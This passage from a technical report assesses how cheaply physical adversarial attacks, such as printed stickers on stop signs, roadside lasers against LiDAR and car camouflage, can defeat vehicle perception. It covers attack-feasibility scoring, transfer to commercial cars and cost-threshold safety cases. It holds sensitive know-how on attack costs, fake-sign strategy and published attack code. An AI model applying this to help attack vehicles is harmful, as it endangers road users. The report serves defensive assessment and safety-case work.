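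Once somebody publishes the sticker pattern, followers with small budgets can afford the attack. Its cost drops from €60,000 to €65, which is below a threshold of €10,000. Because the cost floor covers the whole period *T*, one publication during *T* brings the floor down to €65 or less, even if the person who paid the €60,000 isn't an adversary.

### Scoring a follower

The sticker attack scored 24 points for the first team, which made its feasibility low. For a follower with a pattern that is known to work on the target car, nearly all of those points disappear:

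| Factor | First team | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months, 17 | Up to a day, 0 |
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Layman, 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public, 0 | Public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, 1 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 |
| Sum | 24, low feasibility | 1, high feasibility |

For a severe impact, the risk value rises from 3 to 5. The follower's rating also depends much less on the analyst's assumptions. If the follower needs a week and some skill, the sum is 5. Even if it takes an expert a month to get the attack working, the sum is only 11, which is still high feasibility.

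An attacker who repeats a published laser attack is closer to the boundary between medium and high feasibility. If the device takes up to a month to build (4 points) and the attack relies on public information (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4), these factors total 9 points. Needing an expert adds 6 points, for a total of 15, or medium feasibility. If a proficient amateur can do the work, that adds only 3, for a total of 12, or high feasibility.

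Breier and Hou made the same comparison for attacks on control units that have no specific protection. For their reference values, they assume that the first attacker has unlimited access to a unit. A follower may have the same access, or may have to remove the unit from somebody else's car and put it back unnoticed, which adds 10 points.

| Attack | First attacker | Follower, unlimited access | Follower, somebody else's car |
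|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 13, high |
| Voltage glitch that defeats an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 18, medium |
| Electromagnetic pulse that defeats a software check at start-up | 27, very low | 11, high | 21, low |

The pulse attack scores 16 points lower when repeated, entirely because it takes less time. Breier and Hou still require an expert for the repeat, because the attacker has to find the right position and timing again on each target. A sticker needs no such search when all the cars run the same network, so someone repeating a sticker attack needs less expertise as well as less time.

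#### Whether to count both efforts

Breier and Hou rate a known attack using only the follower's values, unless evidence shows that an attacker must repeat the difficult preparation for every unit. They reason that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which is long enough for procedures and shared secrets to reach other people. If the maker lacks adequate evidence of resistance, they recommend using the follower's values even for unpublished attacks.

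ENISA's evaluators add the points for identifying an attack to the points for exploiting it, because somebody has to do both to complete it. This gives a maker credit for making attacks hard to find. If one network takes a week to defeat and another takes five years, and both attacks are equally easy to repeat, a score based only on the effort of repeating them is the same for both networks, even though most of the second network's service life may pass before anyone finds the attack.

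The sum can hide how well an attack scales. An attack with 20 points for identification and 2 for exploitation gets the same total as one with 11 and 11, but it is far more dangerous to a fleet. In the May 2026 slides *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O’Donoghue (2026) called the scaling of attacks catastrophic for connected devices. He chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, and complained that people apply the smartcard method to products it was not designed for, because few accepted alternatives exist.

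The smartcard scale partly addresses this problem. Work that takes between a week and a month earns 3 points during identification but 6 during exploitation, so time spent repeating an attack counts for more than the same time spent discovering it. After a date set by the certification body, the scheme also stops counting the time spent inventing a new type of attack.

A cost threshold has to hold for the whole period, so the follower's score is the safer one to use. A maker who wants credit for difficult discovery should keep the two scores separate and give a reason to expect that nobody will make the discovery and publish it before *T* ends.

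### Whether a pattern works on a different car

All this assumes that the follower has a pattern that works on the target. Most published patterns come from research networks, and the best evidence on how well they work against real products is a test by Wang and colleagues. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, giving five functions to attack. The team used three attack methods and computed each pattern on two public networks, which gave 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times at 8 km/h, on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine.

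| Attack method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The method with the best published rate failed in every test, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car. The two attacks that succeeded both targeted the stop-sign function of one car model, and they worked on all three runs. The same car read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. A published transfer rate is therefore a poor guide to how a pattern will perform on a particular product.

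Each combination also had only three runs, and by the formula used for face-recognition tests, three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 per cent. Wang and colleagues reply that the results never varied between runs, and that the car had several chances to detect the sign on each approach. That makes a high success rate unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a pattern that works on one approach in ten.

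#### Why it is easier to fake a sign than to hide one

The team suggests that much of the difference comes from the memory for signs described earlier. To test this memory, the researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there, whereas ordinary tracking software drops an object after about three seconds.

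Suppose a car has *k* separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and an attack succeeds with probability *s* at each one. Since hiding a sign takes success every time and faking one takes a single success:

> chance of hiding = *s*^*k*
>
> chance of faking = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, the attacker hides a sign on 3 per cent of approaches and fakes one on 97 per cent. Older studies would have reported 50 per cent for both, because they averaged the success rate over the approach.

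Wang and colleagues then applied a version of this calculation to printed patterns and six research networks that the attacker had not studied. The average success rate of the three hiding attacks fell from 39 to 13 per cent. A faking attack by one of the same methods reached 64 per cent. Someone who downloads a pattern and cannot test it would therefore do better with a fake sign than with a hiding attack, at least if commercial cars behave like these networks. The team did not test fake signs on the four cars.

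Memory can't fully explain the attacks' failures, however. Of the two cars that recognised stop signs, the one without such memory resisted all six hiding attacks, while two of the attacks defeated the one with it. Some other feature of these products must matter at least as much, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows what it is.

### What a low transfer rate costs the attacker

A success rate of 6.67 per cent sounds reassuring, but an attacker can find out which pattern works before going near a junction. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each. If every new pattern had a 6.67 per cent chance of working, an attacker would need 15 on average:

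> expected number of patterns = 1/0.0667 = 15

Printing the 15 patterns costs €75 at €5 each, and renting the car costs €100, as assumed earlier. The test takes about two and a half hours. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one working pattern, the attacker needs 44 patterns, which cost €320 including the car and take most of a day to test. The low rate therefore adds a few hundred euros to *F* but nothing to *m*, because the attacker uses only the pattern that passed the test.

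Patterns do not really succeed at random, though. On one function, two of the six patterns worked, while on the other four, none of 24 did. An attacker willing to attack any of the cars could rent all four models and print the 12 patterns for €460, and would find the vulnerable one, but an attacker targeting a particular model might print hundreds of stickers without success. Six failures are not enough to tell which situation applies, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 39 per cent.

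The calculation also leaves out the cost of computing the patterns, and 44 patterns based on nearly the same idea will probably fail together. A pattern that works at 8 km/h in bright sunshine may also fail at 50 km/h in the evening, so a careful attacker has to pay for more tests. A student group could still afford these added costs.

### Transfer in studies from 2026

Recent attacks transfer well between some research networks. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi in a printed pattern to hide it from networks that combine six camera images into one overhead map of the surroundings. They attacked the map rather than the final list of objects because many driving systems compute such a map.

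The pattern removed 50 per cent of detections by the network the team had used to compute it, and an average of 51 per cent by three others. The attack therefore worked about as well without knowledge of the target network. The computation took about 20 hours on one GPU, or about $40 at the $2 an hour that *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, charges for a comparable processor.

The 51 per cent result is not a reliable guide to how the attack would perform on a commercial car. The three sign attacks also averaged about 51 per cent on networks that the attacker had not studied, but they failed in 28 of 30 commercial tests. Lyu and colleagues used photographs from a camera platform and did not test whether a car would brake. Their pattern fits only one shape of vehicle, so an attacker with a differently shaped car has to compute a new one.

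Other teams report similar success in limited conditions:

- *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested a camouflage on a 1:18 model car. It succeeded 66 to 73 per cent of the time against three groups of detection networks. The researchers also put a pattern designed for an SUV on a sports car and a minibus, where it remained effective.
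- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches computed on two detectors at once. They also worked on detectors that the researchers had not used, and still worked after printing.

Attacks on software that plans the car's path transfer less well. *Off the Rails* (2026) altered the camera images of four planning models and tried each alteration on the other three. The alterations hardly transferred between models with different designs and transferred only partially within one family. In *UniAda* (2026), three attack methods transferred weakly from one driving model to another.

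Attacks also lose some of their effect when printed. *STROKE* (2026) fooled an image classifier 99 per cent of the time with digital images, but only 46 per cent of the time when a phone photographed printed copies from 20 centimetres away. An older method in the same test fell from 85 to 52 per cent, so a follower who picks an attack by its digital score may well pick one that works less well in print.

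These results suggest that an attack transfers when the two systems share the part it disturbs. An attacker may need to develop a pattern only once for all the carmakers that buy the same camera and software from one supplier, but may have to start again for each brand that designs its own network.

### Published code

Published code brings a later attacker closer to the complete script that ENISA assumes. *SLAMSpoof* has publicly released software that chooses where to put a roadside laser to disturb a vehicle's estimate of its position. The attacker first drives the victim's route with a LiDAR and records the surroundings. The software then works out which objects the positioning method depends on most and where one laser could overwrite the readings from them. Random attacks had failed because a vehicle surrounded by buildings can find its position from the objects the laser doesn't affect.

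Without that software, an attacker would have to understand the mathematics of matching LiDAR scans, but with it, being able to run a program and read a map may be enough. In Annex G, reducing the required expertise from expert to proficient removes 3 points, and reducing the work from two months to one week removes 16. The attacker still needs the laser and the skill to build it, and the method assumes a fixed route and a victim that positions itself by LiDAR alone.

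Lyu and colleagues also released their code, and public libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contain ready-made versions of many standard attacks on image classifiers. For an attack that exists only on a computer, such code may cut months of programming to days.

However, published code often stops working. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that proposed defences against manipulated images and came with public code. They could not get most of the programs to run within a few hours, usually because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They got the defences from 46 papers to work. Attack code probably ages similarly, so a follower may have to pay for repairs, at a cost somewhere between *m* and *F*.

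### AI assistance

AI agents can do such repairs, and may also be able to devise attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested this on digital images by giving agents a description of a defence and its code, and asking for a program that produces images to defeat it. The best agent broke 21 per cent of 51 real defences. Another broke 75 per cent of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13 per cent of the real ones. Giving the agents the paper that described a successful attack did not help much, so agents at that time were poor at following published attacks.

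Those agents used models that are now badly out of date. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes a harder test of attacks on real defence code and puts the model fees for a complete run at $50 to $200.

#### Evidence from software hacking

Researchers have measured costs more closely for ordinary software flaws, where an agent can test its work on a computer. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced known flaws in the Linux operating system in tens of minutes, for $4 to $5 per case including failures. In *NICE* (2026), an agent wrote a tested recipe for reproducing each flaw, at an average cost of $0.73. Anyone can then run the recipe without the AI model, so the $0.73 counts toward *F* and the cost of later runs toward *m*.

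Agents have more trouble when they need the real target. *ReproBench* (2026) tested whether five models could reproduce 30 flaws from scratch. For many of the flaws, the models had to get a device's software running on another machine. Only 11 of the 150 flaw-model pairs earned nearly full marks for triggering the flaw on the real software.

#### What this means for physical attacks

Nobody appears to have measured how well an AI agent can turn a published physical attack into a sticker that works on a road. Results from software don't carry over directly, because an agent can run a program a thousand times for almost nothing, while testing each sticker takes a printer, a car and daylight. An agent can still write the code, choose the patterns and analyse the results. The remaining work for stickers is a day with a rented car, and for lasers somebody also has to build and aim the device.

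Even that limited help could change the rating of an attack that nobody has published. If an agent cuts the first team's work on the sticker from six months to less than one, the score falls from 24 to 11, and the feasibility rises from low to high. If a proficient amateur can then replace the expert, the score falls to 8. The labour cost falls from €60,000 to €10,000 or less. Rating schemes have barely begun to account for AI agents. O’Donoghue's slides list them as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a software flaw and exploit it.

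### When inside knowledge stops mattering

New methods can also remove the need for a manufacturer's secrets. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, November 2026) uses a simulated lane-keeping system to compare two attackers who send false position data without triggering the car's alarms. One knows the confidential design of the control system, while the other records normal network traffic and fits a standard statistical model to it. Both attack the car's internal network, so these are not physical attacks in the sense used here.

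Both attackers pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course, enough to leave its lane, and kept it outside for about nine seconds. None of the seven alarm systems went off more than 2.4 per cent of the time during either attack, against about 1 per cent in normal driving. But the two attacks received very different scores:

| Factor | With design knowledge | With recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
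| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 21, low feasibility | 8, high feasibility |

Of the 13-point drop, 7 points come from inside knowledge and 3 each from expertise and time. The attacker still has to get into the car's network and intercept one signal. The researchers chose the scores themselves and simulated only one slow, light vehicle. Even so, publication did not make the car easier to attack. The rating of 21 had always been too high, because it was based on the assumption that an attacker needed inside knowledge.

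Kühr and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when they gave 11 points for full knowledge of a perception network. A maker should count secrecy towards the cost of an attack only after someone has seriously tried to attack without the secret information.

### What keeps the cost up

Software updates are the main advantage that a car has over a smartcard. O'Donoghue notes that smartcards are often difficult or impossible to update, while manufacturers regularly patch connected devices. A new perception network may no longer respond to a sticker designed to fool the old one. Because the car remembers signs it has detected, an update can defeat a hiding attack by letting the car detect the sign just once on its approach, whereas defeating a fake sign requires the car to reject it every time.

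Retraining can work well against a known pattern. Lyu and colleagues retrained their networks on 500 examples of the camouflaged car. The attack had lowered their main network's detection score from 0.62 to 0.19, and retraining brought it back to 0.62. A smaller version recovered only from 0.29 to 0.48, compared with 0.72 for a normally painted car. An adaptive attacker would compute a new pattern against the retrained network.

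Updating a driving model doesn't always stop an old attack pattern. To test whether patterns transfer across updates, Sun and colleagues computed them for one version of a model and used them in simulation against a version with a different design, and then against the same version after further training. The patterns worked about as well as when the attacker knew the victim's model. The versions shared the same basic image-processing network, as successive releases from one carmaker probably do.

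When an update does stop a pattern, the attacker loses only part of *F*, because the method and the code can be reused. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the maker releases a new network every six months for 15 years and that each one defeats every known pattern. For each release, the attacker spends about €40 on computing and €175 on a day with a rented car, or €6,450 over 30 releases. The maker has to retrain the network and repeat its safety tests 30 times. Frequent updates still stop followers who have only an old sticker and don't know how to make a new one, which probably describes most vandals.

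Better sensors, such as the newer camera that did not misread McAfee's taped sign, mostly protect new cars. Cars already sold with the old sensor usually keep it until they are scrapped.

Variety between vehicles limits how much harm one sticker can do. Suppose 5,000 cars pass a junction each day and 1 per cent of them are a vulnerable model. The sticker then affects at most 50 cars a day. The attacker still pays €65, so the cost per affected car is a hundred times higher than if every car were vulnerable. Variety doesn't protect a taxi company that runs a thousand identical vehicles, or the owners of a particular model if an attacker has singled them out.

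Hardware is the most dependable obstacle because it can't be downloaded. Each new attacker still has to buy the parts for the €2,300 device, assemble it and aim it, so a vandal with €1,000 can't carry out the attack even with perfect instructions. This protection doesn't apply to stickers, and it weakens if people start to sell or lend finished devices.

These obstacles have to last as long as the car. If a maker supports a model with updates for 10 years and the cars stay on the road for 15, a pattern that works on the final release will keep working for five years. During that time a follower pays €65 per junction, and the maker can raise that price only by resuming updates or switching the function off.

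## What a safety case may rest on a cost threshold

A maker who uses a cost threshold in a safety case has to persuade an assessor or regulator that the figure is meaningful. None of the main rules and standards appears to set a minimum attack cost, judging by their published scopes and summaries, so the maker has to choose one and defend it.

### What the rules ask for

The UN rules for fully driverless systems take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists the approval regulation as number 185. According to a session report in the database, Japan's representative explained when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on pass-or-fail criteria. The database's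 summary of a companion regulation, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), lists virtual, track and real-world testing among the maker's duties, but no level of attacker effort.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets separate approval rules for cybersecurity. The manufacturer must identify the critical elements of a vehicle type and carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that includes the operating environment and interactions with external systems, according to The Art of Service's *UNECE WP.29 R155 R155-VTA-RISK*. A road sign is arguably part of that environment. Where the regulation mentions technical feasibility, it means the feasibility of the defence. For approvals first issued before July 2024, a manufacturer that finds a listed protective measure technically infeasible must use another one and give the authority its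 assessment, according to an amendment on GlobalAutoRegs.

The third edition of UL 4600 (UL, 2023) is a standard for building and assessing safety cases for automated vehicles. It covers misleading sensor data, malicious physical acts by pedestrians and other road users, and physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. It includes a general requirement for a security plan but leaves most details of information security to other standards. The maker must consider each listed hazard and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. The maker may exclude a hazard from the car's operating conditions, but must then argue that the exclusion itself creates no unacceptable risk. For example, the safety case for a car that does not operate in snow must still cover snow that nobody forecast. UL 4600 does not specify how much risk society should accept.

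ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that a maker can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data, while UL 4600 explicitly covers vulnerability to manipulated inputs. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents ISO/TS 5083 as a complement to UL 4600.

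These measures come without a required level of resistance. Pavlitska and colleagues' own assessment has the same gap. They rate the sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as a high risk and respond with adversarial training and better physical robustness, but don't state how hard the attack must become before the risk is acceptable.

### Targeted attack feasibility

The closest thing to a threshold in automotive standards is targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility rating that an item should have once its security controls are in place. It comes from ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a supplement to ISO/SAE 21434. Krzeszewski (2024) explains in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS* that TAF is needed because engineers often decide to reduce a risk after assessing it, and then need a way to specify how strong the countermeasures should be and to judge whether they are strong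 enough.

TAF has three levels. The table adds the Annex G point ranges and the example risk values for a severe impact.

| Level | Attack feasibility after controls | Points | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAF 1 | Medium | 14–19 | 4 |
| TAF 2 | Low | 20–24 | 3 |
| TAF 3 | Very low | 25 or more | 2 |

Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* gives the example of a customer developing a system in which a secure gateway protects a component bought from a supplier. The customer asks for TAF 1 on the component's communication path, so the supplier has to reduce the feasibility of an attack through that path to medium. The supplier can choose the method, and the customer does not have to reveal the whole system's architecture.

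A carmaker could buy a camera and its sign-recognition software in the same way. A carmaker that acts on risks rated 3 or higher would have to ask for TAF 3 on any attack that hides a stop sign, because the impact is severe. But TAF depends on the feasibility rating, so it has the same weaknesses. The sticker attack scored 24 points for the team that devised it, which meets TAF 2, and 1 point for a follower, which doesn't meet TAF 1. A supplier who used the attack-vector method and classed the sticker as physical could claim TAF 3 for a camera with no defence. A contract therefore has to name the rating method and state that the rating is for a follower.

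TAF is also only guidance. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (December 2025) still expected it to appear in an informative annex, so a company could ignore it and still conform to the document. The document's publication has slipped repeatedly. Krzeszewski expected it in October 2025 and Wooderson in early 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists a draft dated July 2026. Breier and Hou describe the document as "under publication". Krzeszewski expected work on a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434, drawing on the new material, to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so TAF is unlikely to enter the main standard before 2029.

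#### Why an assurance level is something else

PAS 8475 also develops cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which set how thoroughly engineers have to work. A higher level requires more kinds of testing, deeper analysis and more independent review. CALs are easy to mistake for levels of protection, but a team could work to the highest CAL and still find that a €5 sticker defeats its camera, or do hardly any testing and happen to have a camera that no sticker fools.

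The difference affects who checks the work. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, proposes no compulsory assessment at CAL 1. At CAL 2, the assessor should not report to the same direct superior as the team. At CAL 3, the assessor should be independent of the whole department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

A maker needs both a result and a reason to trust it, so a cost threshold should come with a demanding cybersecurity assurance level (CAL). The existing method may assign a low one. Breier and Hou show that the example in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a physical attack CAL 2 if its impact is severe and CAL 1 if its impact is major, on a scale of four levels. The drafts of PAS 8475 have only three levels and allow engineers to consider how well a component is separated from outside connections. In Krzeszewski's diagrams,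 a secure gateway between a component and the internet lowers the risk, but a gateway can't block the light from a sticker, which enters through the lens.

### A sample claim for stop signs

Suppose a maker wants to rest part of its safety case on the cost of hiding a stop sign. The claim could read:

> This claim covers model M, running software R, for 12 months after release, as it approaches permanent stop signs in daylight at 30 to 50 km/h. No physical attack that needs at most €10,000 in purchases and at most 24 person-months of work makes the vehicle miss a sign that a human driver can read, and so enter the junction without stopping, on half or more of these approaches.

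The supporting entries, with invented evidence, are:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Four students working for six months, with published research, a used car of the same model and no help from insiders |
| Harm | The car enters the junction without stopping because it missed the sign |
| Period | 12 months, or until the next software release if that comes sooner |
| Evidence | Five outside teams each spent the full budget and failed. Each had earlier found at least eight of ten known attacks on an older release |
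| Assumptions | Cars on the road have the tested camera and software. Attackers cannot obtain the network |
| Events that void the claim | Someone demonstrates an attack within the budget, the network leaks, or the maker changes the camera or software |

At €10,000 per person-month, each team costs up to €250,000, so the evidence costs about €1.25 million. Most published tests of perception attacks have provided far less evidence than this, and many makers would probably submit less too.

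#### How an assessor would attack it

A good assessor would start with attacks that already exist. UC Irvine (2025) announced the tests by Wang and colleagues under a headline about how cheap and easy sticker attacks are. Most of the stickers failed, but the maker of the one model that missed stop signs at 8 km/h would have to show that the same stickers fail at 30 km/h. If the stickers worked at that speed, showing that any number of teams had failed to fool the model would not help the maker's case.

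The evidence is also weak for what it costs. If five teams fail independently, the success rate for similar teams could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that bound to 10 per cent, about 30 teams would all have to fail, which would cost the maker about €7.5 million.

Under this definition of harm, a sticker that works on 40 per cent of approaches doesn't violate the claim, even though it would make about 400 cars run the sign each day if a thousand cars of this model passed the junction. The assessor could insist on a limit of one approach in a hundred. Clearing a single sticker would then take about 300 approaches without a missed sign and cost €12,500 at the track prices assumed earlier. Clearing the best 40 stickers from the five teams would cost another €500,000.

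The safety case must also address conditions outside the claim, because attackers can wait for dusk or choose a road where cars approach at 60 km/h. UL 4600 requires the maker to justify excluding such cases. A fake stop sign on a fast road would need a separate claim, since a network that rarely misses signs may be more likely to detect ones that aren't there.

The assumption that attackers cannot obtain the network is weak, because the attacker owns a car that contains it. The maker could avoid relying on this assumption by giving the network to the test teams. Their failure to fool it would then be much more informative, though the maker might worry that the network would leak.

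The assessor's hardest question is how the cars will stay safe once the claim is void. A university with a larger budget might publish a working pattern in the third month, and a vandal could then repeat the attack for €65. The claim would lapse while the cars were still on the road, so the safety case needs a fallback that does not depend on the threshold, such as stopping at every stop sign on the digital map or keeping the cars away from unmapped junctions.

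Not every assessor will examine the claim this closely. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but not an external one, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. An assessor could therefore confirm that the claim cites five test reports without asking whether five are enough. The maker also doesn't have to publish the safety case.

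### Whether evidence rules for chips suit perception

Breier and Hou propose a stricter rule for attacks on control units. A maker gets no credit for resistance until it has the right kind of evidence, and they set out three levels:

| Level | Resistance | Typical case | What the maker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | May be argued | No attacker in scope can reach the target, or the harm is negligible | A recorded reason and its assumptions |
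| H1 | Must be documented | Severe harm, confined to the attacked unit | A summary of an evaluation that covers the exact function and configuration |
| H2 | Must be demonstrated | Severe harm that spreads to other units or defeats a control on which others depend | Test results on production-representative hardware and software, open to the maker's review |

A published attack on a comparable component raises H1 to H2. A description of the defence does not count as evidence at H1 or H2, because defences can fail in ways their designers didn't expect. Breier and Hou mention an error check meant to protect a cipher from laser faults, which failed because the laser usually changed several neighbouring bits at once.

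Evidence can change a rating a great deal. In one example, an attack on secret keys in a security chip scores 27 points when the supplier's evaluation is available, which gives very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. Without the evaluation, the same attack scores 8 points, which gives high feasibility and a risk value of 5. The maker has to reopen the decision if the architecture or the set of attackers changes, if the unit acquires a new secret or security decision, or if someone publishes an attack on a component family in the vehicle.

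Breier and Hou tried the method on ten published attacks. If the harm was at least major, the method would have required demonstrated resistance in eight cases and documented resistance in two. All ten attacks had succeeded, so this test could not show whether the method requires too much evidence for secure products.

The method's central rule suits perception, although the method doesn't transfer automatically to sensor spoofing. A maker that says it used adversarial training has described a defence, but it should get no credit for that defence until a test shows that it works on the production camera with the release software.

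Sorting attacks into levels works less well for perception networks. Hiding a stop sign can kill, and the same sticker can work on every car with the same software, so the attack belongs in H2. So do most physical attacks on the detection of signs, pedestrians or vehicles. The levels help a maker decide where to spend a limited testing budget on a control unit, but almost every serious attack on a perception network ends up at the top level, so the maker still has to decide what to test first.

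The default scores don't transfer either, because they come from attacks on unprotected chips and perception has no equivalent set. Scoring every untested car as if a downloaded sticker would defeat it could be too harsh, since most of the stickers tested on commercial cars failed. A maker can quickly correct the score for known patterns by testing them, which took Wang and colleagues only about two hours per car. Such a test gives no evidence about patterns designed for that car, so any credit should cover only attackers who reuse the tested patterns.

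Deciding when a published attack is close enough to reopen the case is also difficult. A chip's part number identifies its component family, but a new release of a perception network may share most of its image processing with the last one, or very little. Researchers publish attacks on public networks so often that reopening the case for every paper would keep it open permanently. A workable rule might be to retest whenever somebody defeats a production car, or a network from the same supplier as the maker's own, and to withdraw credit only if the attack works in the retest.

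### The case for accepting cars by a threshold

Supporters can say that a cost claim is testable. Anyone who hides the sign for €500 refutes the sample claim, whereas no track test can refute the statement that a car poses no unreasonable risk from attack. However, failed attacks do not prove a cost claim, and a maker can pass more easily by hiring weak testers. Testability is therefore a good reason to use a threshold only if someone other than the maker chooses the testers.

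Thresholds could also let buyers and regulators compare cars. Two makers who assume the same harm and adversary and use the same test method can compare their results directly, which they can't do with two long safety arguments. Wooderson lists comparable results from accredited laboratories among the benefits of independent security evaluation. He also lists the usual complaints that it is slow, expensive and hard to extend to the variety of systems in a car. If each maker runs its own test, differences in the results may mostly reflect the skill of the two test teams.

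A cost threshold is also useful in a contract. A carmaker gives its supplier a clearer target by asking for a camera that resists attacks within the student group's budget than by asking for a "robust" one. But the supplier cannot promise that the car will behave safely, because whether a missed detection sends it through a junction depends on the carmaker's memory for signs, its map and its other sensors. A fair contract would apply the threshold to the camera's output and leave the carmaker responsible for what the car does.

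The most persuasive argument for a cost threshold is that the maker needs to know only what an attacker can do, not how often people will attack. There is little history for estimating how many people will put computed stickers on signs next year, and one popular video could change any estimate.

A cost threshold still relies on a guess about how often attacks will happen. The UN standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk depends partly on frequency. A maker who sets the threshold at the student group's budget has in effect assumed that better-funded attackers will be too rare to matter, or that someone else will stop them. A written adversary profile makes that assumption visible, so a regulator can disagree with it, whereas an invented attack rate multiplied into a risk estimate is much harder to notice. This advantage of thresholds is larger when the regulator writes the profile.

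### The case against

No one has proven a minimum cost for a successful attack on vehicle perception. The same is true of ciphers, but they have a large safety margin that a €10,000 threshold lacks. The comparison with ciphers better supports a narrower claim, that stated teams with a stated budget failed to mount a successful attack. A safety case can combine that claim with other protections.

A cost threshold also does not reflect the size of the harm unless the maker builds it in. A perception system can meet a €10,000 threshold even if a €15,000 attack could stop 5,000 cars, at €3 per car. The same system would fail if a €9,000 attack could fool one car at one junction. This will matter more as fleets grow. The International Energy Agency forecasts up to three million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Straits Times.

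The maker can respond by setting a higher threshold for harm on a larger scale, for instance €10,000 for one junction and €1 million for a hundred. On the earlier figures, the developer of a sticker pays €66,500 to attack a hundred junctions, which is above the lower threshold but far below the higher one. Separate thresholds therefore solve the problem in principle, and in this example the car should not be accepted.

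Another objection is that makers will tend to test attacks whose costs are known. Stickers and lasers come with parts lists, so a laboratory can easily write a test for them. Mirrors, odd lighting and combinations of ordinary objects may go untested because nobody has worked out what they cost. A maker's engineers will improve whatever the test measures. An assessor can reduce this incentive by reserving part of the budget for attacks that the testers choose themselves, and by giving no credit for resistance to a kind of attack that nobody has tried. However, the assessor can withhold credit only for gaps it can think of.

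The last complaint is that a figure such as €10,000 looks more precise than it is, because it depends on assumptions about wages, borrowed equipment and the skill of a few teams. Changing the rate for a specialist from €10,000 to €5,000 a month cuts the price of the six-month sticker attack from €60,000 to €30,000, even though the car has not changed. Supporters can use broad steps, such as €1,000, €10,000 and €100,000, and report money, time and skills separately. With broad steps, small errors don't matter unless the estimate is near a boundary. Broad steps also make it harder to present a modest improvement as a new level of safety.

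These objections outweigh the arguments in favour if the threshold is the only reason for accepting a car. Most of the replies narrow the claim or add something to the threshold, such as an independent laboratory, a fallback or a second threshold. A maker can get much of the benefit from uses that need less evidence.

### Uses that need less evidence

#### A minimum test

A regulator could require every car to resist a low-budget attacker before it goes on sale, and reject cars that fail without treating a pass as proof of security. This approach fits because the available evidence can refute a claim about how much an attack costs but cannot prove it.

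To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a hundred attackers with the vandal's €1,000 would succeed, testers need to make about 300 attempts, all of which must fail, at a total cost of €300,000. That is affordable for a new model, though a small company might struggle to repeat it for every release. Vandals follow instructions, so the testers should start with the best published patterns instead of inventing their own.

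A vehicle maker may advertise a pass on a cost-threshold test as protection against hackers in general, which the test does not show. The certificate should therefore state the attacker budget, the attacks and the software version used in the test.

#### A ranking of defences

Cost figures can also help a maker choose between defences, even if the absolute values are wrong. The maker gives the same team the same budget before and after each change and records the cheapest attack that works. If the assumed wage rate for the team is 50% too high, it is too high in both measurements.

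In the earlier example, a better LiDAR raised the cost of the laser attack by €35,000, but the €400 painted board remained the cheapest way to hide an obstacle. Retraining the network might raise the cost of the board attack to only €3,000, but it would be worth more than the better LiDAR because it would make the cheapest attack more expensive. The maker should then look again for attacks that cost less than €3,000.

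The team has to know about each defence and adapt its attacks to it. Otherwise, defences that happen to block older attacks will rank too high. Errors in the assumed wage also cancel out less well when one attack's cost is mostly labour and another's is mostly equipment.

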